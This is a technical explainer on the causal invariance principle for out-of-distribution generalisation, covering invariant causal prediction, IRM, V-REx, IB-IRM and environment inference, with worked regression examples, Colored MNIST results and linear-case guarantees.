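# The invariance principle for out-of-distribution generalisation, from tables and images to graphs

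## What the invariance principle says

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means predicting well on data that come from a different distribution than the training data, such as patients at a new hospital or a new family of molecules. The invariance principle, which comes from the study of causation, is one account of when this is possible. Under this principle, a predictor should keep working when conditions change if it uses only the causes of the label, because those causes go on producing the label in the same way. The predictor may fail if it uses features that merely accompanied the label in the training data. Researchers first developed the methods and guarantees for Euclidean data, meaning fixed-length vectors or regular grids such as tables and images. They later extended the principle to graphs, such as molecules and citation networks, where a method has to find the causes within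 structures that vary in size.

### Cows, camels and environments

The standard illustration is a classifier that tells cows from camels. In the version from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), most cows in the training photographs stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green pictures "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

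Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, observed the cow-on-the-beach failure in a commercial image tagger. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal. They also measured the effect with wildlife cameras, which stay in one place, so each camera's background hardly changes. Their classifier got 19% of animal pictures wrong at the ten locations it had trained on and 41% wrong at nine new locations in the same region, although the mix of species was similar.

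Much larger models still make mistakes of this kind. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, assembled 124 picture questions with a misleading cue, such as an open umbrella on a sunny day. None of the fifteen vision-language models they tested beat random guessing (40.7%) on these questions, though the models answered 64% to 85% of ordinary questions correctly. Part of that gap is due to selection, because the questions came from the errors of one model, GPT-4o, and the 124 are what remained of nearly 56,000. The test therefore shows that such shortcuts exist in models with web-scale training data, but not how common they are. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treats reliance on backgrounds as a fault to be fixed.

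To help a learner tell the animal from the grass, Arjovsky and colleagues propose keeping track of where the data came from. An environment is one set of conditions under which data arise, such as a country, a hospital or a camera, and it has its own distribution. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another. In the pooled data, green looks like a strong sign of a cow. If the two sets are kept apart, a learner can see that the strength of this link varies, while the animal's shape is related to the label in the same way in both. Shape is then an invariant feature, one whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Background colour is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but whose relation to the label changes between environments. The common practice of shuffling all examples together before splitting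 them into training and test sets discards the information about which environment each example came from.

The goal also needs a precise form. Write R^e(f) for the risk of a predictor f in environment e, that is, its expected loss there. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error on the pooled training data. OOD generalisation in the sense of Arjovsky and colleagues asks for a small worst-case risk,

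R^OOD(f) = max R^e(f), with e ranging over all environments,

and "all" includes those that nobody has observed. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the example of data from ten countries, where the larger set contains every other country in the world.

Minimising worst-case risk can mean discarding useful information, a drawback that Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) examine in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. Suppose cows appear on grass, and camels on sand, 95% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. A predictor that ignores the background is the best choice for an environment where that share falls to zero. Wherever the share stays above one half, the background is still informative, and this predictor doesn't use it. Worst-case risk is therefore the right target only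 for someone who expects, or cannot rule out, conditions unlike any in the training data.

### Why causes are stable

Which features will turn out invariant depends on how the data come about. A structural causal model describes this with one equation per variable,

Xᵢ ← fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Nᵢ),

where the parents are the direct causes of Xᵢ and the noise terms Nᵢ are independent of one another. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations, for instance by holding a variable at a fixed value, and each intervention yields a new environment. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, use storks to show what the equations add to a correlation. The number of storks is a reasonable predictor of birth rates in Europe. But it does not appear in the equation for births, so a change in the stork population would leave the birth rate where it was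 and ruin the prediction.

None of this helps unless replacing one equation leaves the others unchanged. This is the assumption of independent causal mechanisms. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) states that intervening on one mechanism does not change any other, and that knowing one mechanism gives no information about another.

Let Y be the label. The invariance principle is that if no environment changes Y's own equation, the distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same in every environment, whatever changes elsewhere in the system. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial, since that distribution depends only on Y's equation and Y's noise, and neither has changed. The economist Trygve Haavelmo made this observation in 1943.

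The guarantee holds only if the environment does not act on the label directly. It fails, for example, if two hospitals apply different criteria for the same diagnosis. Leaving out one of the direct causes can also break the invariance, and so can a hidden variable that influences both the label and its causes.

Under the same condition, causes are also the right predictors for minimising worst-case risk. For linear models, Bühlmann shows that the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case squared error over all environments that leave Y's mechanism unchanged. This result requires environments that can shift the other variables arbitrarily far. If some variables cannot be intervened on, a predictor can do better. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, note that an effect of Y is as stable as a cause if nobody intervenes on it or on anything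 between it and Y. Their "stable blanket" keeps such effects and drops only the effects of Y that an environment can alter, along with everything downstream of those. For any fixed intervention, a predictor that uses the stable blanket is never worse than one restricted to the causes. "Invariant" and "causal" therefore have different meanings, though much of the literature uses them interchangeably.

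### Invariant causal prediction

Haavelmo reasoned from causes to invariance. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, instead uses invariance to find the causes. It starts from a table with p candidate variables, a label Y, and a record of which environment each row came from.

For every subset S of the candidates, including the empty one, the procedure tests the hypothesis that a regression of Y on S has the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals (the errors left over) in every environment. In the faster of their two versions, Peters and colleagues fit one regression to the pooled data and check whether the residuals have equal means and variances across environments. The output is the intersection of all the subsets that the test does not reject.

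In one example from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the knockout experiments than in the observational data, so the empty set fails the test. When the regression includes the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant, so the subset {YPL273W} passes. The method identifies YPL273W as a cause unless a subset without it also passes.

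The guarantee comes from taking the intersection of the subsets that pass the test. The set of true causes is one of the subsets tested, and a valid test at level α keeps it with probability at least 1 − α. When it is kept, the intersection contains only true causes. So, with probability at least 1 − α, every variable in the output is a direct cause. The output may omit some causes, however, or be empty. With a single environment, the empty set always satisfies the hypothesis, so the method returns no variables. More varied environments rule out more subsets. In a linear Gaussian model, a separate intervention on each variable other than Y identifies every cause, and in some causal graphs one well-placed intervention is enough.

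With p variables, there are 2^p subsets to search. Ten variables give 1,024, twenty give over a million, and thirty over a billion. Peters and colleagues describe ways to shorten the search. It can stop as soon as the accepted subsets have no variable in common, and if there are at most s causes, the work grows only like p^s. An analyst can also discard most variables beforehand with an ordinary regression. The problem is still hard in general. Gu and colleagues proved that just deciding whether any non-trivial invariant subset exists is NP-hard, even for linear models with two environments and exactly known covariances, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

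### A regression with three variables

A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues makes the principle concrete. The data obey three equations:

X₁ ← Gaussian(0, σ²)
Y ← X₁ + Gaussian(0, σ²)
X₂ ← Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

X₁ is the cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of it. There are two training environments, one with σ² = 10 and the other with σ² = 20. Least squares offers three ways to predict Y:

| Predict Y from | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Mean squared errors |
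|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ (cause) | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ (effect) | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 and 0.952 |

The coefficient on the cause is 1 both times because it comes from Y's equation. The coefficient on the effect is the covariance of X₂ and Y divided by the variance of X₂, which equals σ²/(σ² + ½) and so changes with σ². *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) gives the general reason. The distribution of an effect given its cause is a separate mechanism, but the distribution of a cause given its effect depends on both that mechanism and the distribution of the cause, so it changes when either does.

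When the regression includes both variables, X₁ and X₂ act as noisy readings of Y, with noise variances σ² and 1 respectively. Least squares gives weight 1/(σ² + 1) to the cause, X₁, and σ²/(σ² + 1) to the effect, X₂, so the weight on X₂ increases as the step from X₁ to Y gets noisier.

Regression on the cause has the highest training error, at least ten times that of either of the other two regressions. ERM on an equal mixture of the two environments gives X₁ a weight of 0.0625 and X₂ a weight of 0.9375, and its mean squared error is below 1 in both environments.

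Suppose a new environment replaces the third equation and holds X₂ at a fixed value, with σ² = 10. Y behaves as before, since X₂ plays no part in producing it. If the value is 0, the ERM predictor's error rises from 0.92 to 18.8, while the causal predictor's error stays at 10. If the value is one million, the ERM predictor puts Y at about 937,500, although Y has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 4.5. Fixing X₂ at a large enough value can make the error arbitrarily large for any linear rule that gives X₂ a nonzero weight. Over all the environments that Arjovsky and colleagues allow, which also include changes to X₁, "predict X₁" is the only linear rule with a finite worst-case risk.

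Invariant causal prediction does not find that rule here. The residual Y − X₁ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so given enough data the test rejects {X₁} along with the other three subsets. The method works if the environments differ only in the variance of X₁, say 10 and 20, and the variance of Y's noise stays at 10. Then {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass, because the steps from X₁ to Y and from Y to X₂ are the same in both environments, while the empty set and {X₂} fail. The intersection of the passing sets is {X₁}, the true cause. In this variant, a forecaster who knew that nobody would intervene on X₂ would do better to use both variables, with an error of 0.909 instead of 10, which is the point Kühne and colleagues make about stable effects.

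Arjovsky and colleagues require only that the average of Y given its causes stays the same, so that the noise can change. Another reason they looked beyond subsets of variables is that the variables in a photograph are pixels, and no pixel is a cause of "cow". Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), therefore learns features instead of selecting them from a list.

### Graphs and message passing

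A graph consists of nodes and edges that connect pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the atoms are the nodes and the chemical bonds are the edges. Ethanol, without its hydrogen atoms, is a graph of three nodes in a row: carbon, carbon, oxygen. Each node carries a vector of node features, which in the simplest case records the element, say (1, 0) for carbon and (0, 1) for oxygen. Another molecule may have fifty atoms and several rings, and the numbering of the atoms is arbitrary, so graphs don't have a fixed list of columns as tables do.

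A graph neural network (GNN) handles this by computing a vector for each node from the node's surroundings. In one step of message passing, every node collects its neighbours' vectors and combines them with its own. If combining means adding, the first carbon of ethanol has one carbon neighbour and moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0). The middle carbon is bonded to a carbon and an oxygen and becomes (2, 1). The oxygen becomes (1, 1). The two carbons started with the same vector but now have different ones, because only the middle carbon is bonded to the oxygen. A second step takes the first carbon to (4, 1), where the 1 comes from the oxygen two bonds away. A real GNN also multiplies the vectors by learned weights and applies a nonlinear function at each step. After k steps, a node's vector depends on its ego-graph of radius k, which is the node and everything within k edges of it.

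GNNs are used for two kinds of task. In the first, the label belongs to the whole graph, such as whether a molecule dissolves in water. The network combines the node vectors into one, perhaps by adding them, and classifies the result. Each molecule is a separate training example, like a photograph, and the counterpart of the cow's shape may be a subgraph such as the oxygen with its hydrogen.

When the label belongs to a node, there is often only one large graph. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the task may be to predict each paper's subject from its words and from the papers around it. Each paper is an example, so the examples are connected. A paper in the training set may cite one in the test set, and a change in one paper's features also changes the input for its neighbours.

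## Training objectives that search for invariant features

Invariant causal prediction tests subsets of variables one by one. This is impossible for the features a neural network could compute from pixels, words or atoms, because there are infinitely many of them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) replaces the search over subsets with an optimisation problem.

### The IRM problem

Think of the network as two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w, usually the last layer, turns the features into a prediction. (The literature says "classifier" even when the label is a number.) Arjovsky and colleagues require one w that is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment at once:

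minimise Σₑ R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: w minimises R^e(w̄∘Φ) among all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

Without the second condition, this objective is ERM with equally weighted environments. The second condition rules out representations that rely on features like the green background. The link between green pasture and cows varies between countries, so the best weight for "green" also varies and no single w is optimal everywhere. With squared error or cross-entropy, the best classifier outputs the average label given the features. The condition therefore means that E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment, for each feature value h that occurs in all of them.

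This is a two-level problem because the condition contains a further minimisation for each environment. To check one candidate Φ, a program would have to find the best classifier in every environment. Each gradient step on Φ changes these inner problems, so the program would have to solve them again.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) uses game theory to avoid this difficulty. Each environment has its own classifier, and the model predicts with the average of them all. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the error in its own environment. The equilibria of this game are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. Arjovsky and colleagues instead turned the invariance condition into a penalty, giving IRMv1, the version usually used in practice.

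### From IRM to IRMv1

The first step is to add a term D that measures how far w is from optimal in environment e:

Σₑ [R^e(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e)],

where λ sets the weight of invariance against accuracy.

For a linear w and squared error, the squared distance between w and the environment's own least-squares solution is an obvious choice of D, but it can lead gradient descent away from the right representation. In the three-variable regression, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, let Φ = (X₁, cX₂), where c scales the effect, and let w = (1, 0), which uses only the cause. The right representation has c = 0. When σ² = 10, the least-squares solution is (0.091, 0.909/c), since a smaller c needs a larger weight to compensate. The distance therefore grows without limit as c approaches zero and drops to zero only at c = 0 itself, so gradient descent would move c away from zero.

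Arjovsky and colleagues therefore measure how badly w violates the normal equations, the linear equations that define the least-squares solution:

D = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖²,

with the averages taken in environment e. This is zero exactly when w is optimal, and it needs no matrix inversion. In the example it equals 100c² in the first environment and 400c² in the second, two smooth curves with their minimum at c = 0.

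Training could still shrink the penalty D towards zero without making the predictor any more invariant. For example, multiplying Φ by 0.01 and w by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes D 10,000 times smaller. Fixing w in advance and training only Φ prevents this, and Φ can still absorb any rescaling.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear predictor v splits into a representation and a classifier optimal in every environment if and only if v·∇R^e(v) = 0 for every environment e. This condition means that scaling all predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in any environment, to first order. For linear predictors, the fixed w can therefore be the constant 1.0, and Φ can output the prediction itself.

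With a scalar w, D is (up to a constant factor) the squared derivative of the risk with respect to w at w = 1. That derivative also exists for other losses, such as cross-entropy, which gives the general form of IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [R^e(Φ) + λ·‖∇_{w|w=1.0} R^e(w·Φ)‖²] over Φ.

Training keeps w fixed and uses it only to measure the gradient. The implementation multiplies gradients from two separate batches, because squaring the gradient from one small random batch would also square the sampling noise and overstate the squared gradient.

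The regression is small enough to solve by hand. For the predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the derivative is

2[σ²((a + b)² + b² − a − 2b) + b²].

The derivative is zero at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. With a = 0, the model always predicts zero. With a = 1, it follows the causal rule, "predict X₁", which has half the error, so the risk term selects it. At the ERM solution (0.0625, 0.9375), the derivative is about +0.59 in one environment, where smaller predictions would lower the error, and −0.59 in the other, where larger predictions would lower it.

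The weight on X₂ reaches zero only as the penalty's weight, λ, goes to infinity. Even with λ = 100,000, the minimum of the IRMv1 objective puts a weight of about 0.055 on X₂. The sample code from Arjovsky and colleagues weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error. The scalar test is also weaker in nonlinear cases, because a predictor can have zero penalty without being invariant.

### Why older objectives fail on the regression

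ERM fails on this regression because X₂ is the better predictor in both training environments. Two other approaches use the environment labels, which ERM ignores, but they also fail.

One is to minimise the error in the worst training environment, a form of robust optimisation. The error of aX₁ + bX₂ is

σ²[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b²,

which is never lower at σ² = 20 than at σ² = 10. The solution is therefore the least-squares fit for the noisier environment, and its weight on X₂ is 0.952, even more than under ERM. Subtracting a baseline from each environment's error, to allow for its difficulty, does not help. Arjovsky and colleagues show that robust solutions of this kind are stationary points of some weighted average of the training errors. In this regression, every such average gives X₂ a weight between 0.909 and 0.952.

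The other approach, common in domain adaptation, is to learn features that have the same distribution in every environment. This requirement excludes the cause, X₁, because its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. It also excludes every other nonzero linear combination aX₁ + bX₂, because the variance, σ²[(a + b)² + b²] + b², depends on σ².

Matching distributions enforces the wrong invariance, because the frequency of a feature or a label can change while the relation between them stays the same. Suppose half the cases are positive in one environment and 90% in another. A classifier forced to call half the cases positive in both can be right at most 60% of the time in the second: 50% from true positives and 10% from true negatives. (Arjovsky and colleagues, who use this example, put the limit at 20%, which does not follow from their numbers.)

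### V-REx: equal risks

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare environments by their errors alone. Their objective, V-REx, is

minimise Σₑ R^e(f) + β·Var(R¹(f), …, R^m(f)),

where m is the number of training environments. With β = 0 this is ERM, and as β grows the objective forces the errors towards equality.

The argument for equalising errors across training environments relies on extrapolation. If a predictor's error rises between two training environments, it will probably rise further in an environment that differs in the same direction but by more. Minimising the worst training error protects only against mixtures of the training environments. Equalising the errors is meant to protect against more extreme shifts as well, though it can raise the error in the easier environments.

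However, a rule can have equal errors across environments without being causal. In the three-variable regression, the errors at σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 are equal only if a = 0 and b = 1. This rule predicts Y as X₂ and has an error of 1 in both environments, so with a large β, V-REx predicts from the effect instead of the cause. Krueger and colleagues derive this failure themselves. If only the noise in X₂ varied between environments, equal errors would force b = 0 and V-REx would recover the causal rule. The method therefore depends on the label being equally noisy in every environment, whereas IRM requires only that the label's average given the causes stays the same. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) considered the variance penalty theoretically unverified and proposed a slightly modified one.

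V-REx has an advantage over IRM when the mix of inputs changes between environments, a shift that IRM does not address. Krueger and colleagues report that V-REx beat IRM on image tasks that combined this kind of shift with a spurious feature.

### IB-IRM: adding an information bottleneck

The IRM condition sometimes fails to exclude a spurious feature, however many environments there are. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an example with two binary features. The invariant feature, X_inv, is a fair coin flip and equals the label. The spurious feature, X_spu, agrees with the label most of the time, at a rate that varies between environments. The rule "predict 1 if X_inv + 0.9·X_spu is at least 0.95" makes no errors in any training environment, so no classifier can do better and the condition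 holds. But if X_spu takes the value 2 in a new environment, the rule predicts 1 whatever X_inv is.

In this example the invariant features are fully informative (FIIF), meaning that the spurious features add no information about the label once the invariant ones are known. In the regression the invariant features are only partially informative (PIIF), because X₂ is an effect of Y and so carries information about Y's noise.

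For the fully informative case, Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, a preference for predictors that keep as little information about the input as possible. Among invariant predictors with an average error of at most r, IB-IRM takes the one whose output has the lowest entropy h, a measure of how unpredictable the output is:

minimise Σₑ h^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: the average risk is at most r, and w is optimal on Φ in every training environment.

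If the spurious feature agrees with the invariant one 90% of the time, the score X_inv + 0.9·X_spu takes four values and has an entropy of 1.47 bits. X_inv and X_spu each have 1 bit on their own, but X_spu gets 10% of the labels wrong, so a low r excludes it.

Compression can't replace the invariance condition. Suppose the label depends on whether two coin flips match, with some noise, and the spurious feature is a fairly accurate copy of the label. The copy takes 1 bit and the two coins take 2, so compression alone would select the copy. The invariance condition excludes the copy because its accuracy varies between environments.

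Entropy is hard to optimise directly, but limiting the variance also limits the entropy, because the Gaussian distribution has the highest entropy for a given variance. The practical version of IB-IRM therefore adds γ·Var(Φ) to the IRMv1 objective. On the three-variable regression, the exact version gives the same answer as IRM. The invariance condition leaves only "predict zero", with an average error of 30, and "predict X₁", with an average error of 15. Any r between 15 and 30 rules out "predict zero".

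### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built the standard test for these objectives from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They label digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flip each label with probability 0.25, so even a model that recognised every digit would predict the label correctly only 75% of the time. They then colour each image red or green according to its final label, but swap the colour with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

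The causal structure is the same as in the regression, with the digit's shape as X₁ and its colour as X₂. A rule based on colour has errors of 20% and 10% in the two training environments, while one based on shape has an error of 25% in both. ERM and worst-environment training therefore both favour colour. Matching feature distributions would not remove colour either, since about half the images in each environment are red. V-REx, which failed on the regression, should work on this dataset because the label noise is the same in every environment.

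| Objective | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 | Arjovsky and colleagues |
| Worst training environment | 88.9 | 22.3 | Krueger and colleagues |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8 | 66.9 | Arjovsky and colleagues |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 | Krueger and colleagues |
| IB-IRM | not reported | 67.7 | Ahuja and colleagues |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 | Arjovsky and colleagues |
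| Ideal invariant predictor | 75 | 75 | Arjovsky and colleagues |

The three invariance objectives come within about eight points of the ideal, and the differences among them are no larger than the variation between runs. ERM's training accuracy is above 85%, the most that colour and shape together can predict on average, so the network must have memorised some of the noisy labels.

Memorisation matters because a network that fits every training example has almost no error left in any environment, so the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties shrink to nearly nothing. A strong penalty from the start doesn't help either, because it pushes the network towards a constant output before it has learned anything useful. Krueger and colleagues found that raising the penalty after about 100 passes through the data was critical. Such settings are hard to choose without seeing the test environment. When Krueger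 and colleagues chose settings using held-out data from the training environments, in the DomainBed benchmark suite, the scores on Colored MNIST were 52.0% for ERM, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for V-REx. The 67% to 69% in the table therefore depends on well-chosen settings, which a user may have no way of finding.

A second version of the dataset has no label noise, so shape is fully informative. On that version, Ahuja and colleagues measured 60.3% for ERM, 61.5% for IRM and 71.8% for IB-IRM, as expected from their coin example.

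### Inferring environments from pooled data

All of these objectives need environment labels, which many datasets lack. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduces EIIL, which constructs the labels from the mistakes of an ordinary model.

They first train a reference model, for example with ERM, and freeze it. Each training example i then gets a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to environment e, with two environments in their experiments. These probabilities define a soft version of the risk,

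R̃^e = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e)·ℓ(Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where N is the number of examples and ℓ is the loss. EIIL adjusts the probabilities to make the IRMv1 gradient penalty as large as possible. The result is a division of the data under which the reference model looks as far from invariant as it can. A new network then trains from scratch on the inferred environments, with IRM or another objective that uses environment labels.

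On Colored MNIST, the ERM model relies mainly on colour. For a model based on colour, the most extreme division puts images whose colour agrees with their label in one environment and the rest in another. Colour is then right 100% of the time in the first and 0% in the second, a much stronger contrast than the 80% and 90% in the original environments. Creager and colleagues report that IRM does better with the inferred environments than with the original ones. The advantage may be small, since *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) gives test accuracies of 68.0% with the inferred environments and 67.5% with the original ones, with a spread of two to three points between runs.

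EIIL also helped on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures where land birds mostly appear on land and water birds on water. It improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by 18% relative to ERM.

The method works only if the reference model relies on the spurious feature. If shape had been the easier cue in Colored MNIST, the reference model would have used it, and the method would have separated the images whose shape agreed with the label from the rest. IRM would have discarded shape and kept colour. Creager and colleagues say the inferred environments may still be useful when the reference model uses both spurious and invariant features, but they do not guarantee it.

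### A recent use: shortcuts in text

IRMv1 is still used largely in its 2019 form. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) applied it to text classification, training only a linear layer on the 768 output features of a frozen pretrained language model, DistilBERT. The ERM and IRMv1 models therefore had the same trainable parameters and differed only in their training objective.

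The researchers planted three kinds of shortcut in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. In the first, the label determined an inserted word, which matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test data. In the second, a hidden cause influenced both the label and the shortcut. In the third, selective sampling of the texts linked the two.

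IRMv1 had higher test accuracy than ERM in all nine combinations of shortcut and dataset, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The largest gain was on film descriptions with the inserted word, where accuracy was 14.7% with ERM and 72.8% with IRMv1. On data resembling the training environments, IRMv1 was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM because it didn't use the shortcut, which still worked there.

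They also tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in short biographies. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of them in one environment and 80% in the other, and reversed the correlation for testing. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals it reached only 47.1%, which is below chance.

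The penalty weight mattered more when the shortcut itself carried some meaning. In film reviews with inserted actors' names, a weight of λ = 10 raised accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5% and made the classifier slightly less sensitive to the names. A weight of λ = 100 removed most of that sensitivity but lowered accuracy to 70.4%.

In all these experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues knew the shortcut and built environments in which its strength varied. If the shortcut is equally strong in every environment, IRM has no variation to exploit and reduces to ERM. They cite earlier work on natural language inference in which IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, and helped more when researchers built the environments around a known bias.

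## What is guaranteed for tables and images, and under which assumptions

A predictor that satisfies the IRM condition in the training environments is useful only if the condition also holds in new ones. Researchers have proved several results about when it does, nearly all for inputs that are fixed-length vectors.

### Why the theory is about vectors

Invariant causal prediction began with regression on measured variables, where a column has the same meaning in every row and every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues kept much of this structure when they moved towards images. In their theory, each example starts as a vector of hidden variables, some stable and some spurious, and a fixed matrix S mixes them into the observed input X. Individual pixels need no causal meaning, because a linear representation can undo the mixing, but each coordinate of X must be the same mixture of hidden variables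 in every example.

The proofs also assume that the examples within an environment are independent draws from one distribution. Each environment then has well-defined averages, such as E[XXᵀ], and a larger sample gives better estimates of them. Photographs of different animals fit this assumption fairly well.

Images were also convenient for experiments. A researcher can recolour a digit or change the background behind a bird without changing the label, and so knows which feature is spurious and how strongly it correlates with the label. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, made three new versions of Colored MNIST this way. In the first, selective sampling links the colour to the label, and in the second, a hidden common cause links them. The third combines a hidden common cause with the original scheme, where the label determines the colour.

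### The linear theorem for IRM

Arjovsky and colleagues proved their main guarantee for data of the form

Y = g·Z₁ + ε,
X = S(Z₁, Z₂).

Z₁ contains the stable hidden variables, and g contains their weights, which are the same in every environment. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. Z₂ contains the spurious variables, which may depend on Z₁ and ε in any way, and this dependence may vary between environments. The input X has d coordinates, and some linear map must recover Z₁ from it. The three-variable regression is the case where Z₁ = X₁, Z₂ = X₂ and S is the identity.

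Take a linear representation Φ of rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent combinations of the coordinates. The theorem states that if Φ satisfies the IRM condition in the training environments, and these lie in "linear general position" of degree r, then Φ satisfies it in every environment the model allows. General position has two parts. There must be more than d − r + d/r environments. And for every nonzero vector x, the vectors

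E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε],

one for each environment, must span more than d − r dimensions.

Each environment adds equations that Φ has to satisfy, and the second part ensures that the equations are not redundant. Two random halves of one dataset do not satisfy this condition because they supply the same equations twice. Splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable produces differences, but it can also destroy the invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues show that the exceptions have measure zero, so environments that vary at random in all directions will almost surely satisfy the condition.

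"Invariant Risk Minimization" itself calls the required number of environments pessimistic. In the three-variable regression, d = 2 and r = 1, so the theorem requires more than three environments, although two were enough. In the paper's simulations with ten causes and ten effects of the label, a representation of rank 10 would need thirteen environments. The paper reports that with three, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in all eight set-ups. For images, the formula gives impractically large numbers. A Colored MNIST picture, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels with two colour channels, has 392 inputs, so a linear representation of rank 10 would need 422 environments, while the dataset has two for training.

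Arjovsky and colleagues had no theorem for neural networks, which are nonlinear. They hoped to show that each environment also removes one degree of freedom from the set of possible nonlinear representations, but they could not formulate a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it almost always holds.

### Fully and partially informative features

Whether IRM can do better than ERM depends on whether the invariant features are fully informative (FIIF) or only partially informative (PIIF). FIIF requires the label to be independent of the rest of the input, given the invariant features, in every environment. If this fails in even one environment, the case is PIIF.

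Three ways of generating a vector (shape, colour) and its label illustrate the difference. Shape, colour and label are each 0 or 1. Shape takes either value with equal probability, and the table gives the probability that the label is 1 when the shape is 1.

| How the data arise | Colour unknown | Colour = 1 | Colour = 0 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label equals shape; colour copies shape 90% of the time | 1 | 1 | 1 | FIIF |
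| Label is shape, flipped 25% of the time; colour copies shape 90% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | FIIF |
| Label is shape, flipped 25% of the time; colour copies the label 90% of the time | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.25 | PIIF |

The second row shows that label noise alone does not make the features partially informative. In the third row, which follows the original Colored MNIST, the colour carries information about the flip, so it can reverse a prediction based on the shape. Ahuja and colleagues, in the 2021 paper that introduced IB-IRM, argue that most datasets labelled by people are fully informative, since a person who labels a cow looks at the cow. An exception is a picture so blurred that the labeller relies on the background.

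In the partially informative case, ERM converges to the wrong rule even with unlimited data, because the colour improves its predictions. Ahuja and colleagues (2020) prove this for linear and polynomial models and show that IRM comes close to the right rule with finite samples. If the constraint allows a slack of ε, the distance from the right rule is of order √ε and the number of examples needed grows like 1/ε². The requirement on the number of environments is harder to meet. It grows like n^p for n inputs and a polynomial of degree p, so ten inputs and a quadratic relation require about a hundred environments.

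"Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization? A Sample Complexity Perspective" finds that ERM and IRM converge to the same predictor and need similar amounts of data when the relation between the full input and the label is the same everywhere. The paper's experiments support this, as neither method had a clear advantage on the version of Colored MNIST made by selective sampling. IRM did much better than ERM on the three versions where the label or a hidden cause influences the colour.

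### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) derives exactly how many environments IRM needs in one classification model. The label y is +1 or −1. Given the label, the invariant features follow a Gaussian distribution with mean y·μ_c, which is the same in every environment. The model also has d_e "environmental" features, whose mean y·μ_e and variance can both change between environments. The input is a function f of all these features, and f loses no information.

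If f is linear and there are more than d_e environments, then, barring degenerate cases, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM condition with a nonzero classifier ignores the environmental features. With d_e or fewer environments and linearly independent means, some representation uses those features, satisfies the condition and has a lower error than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it over the invariant predictor.

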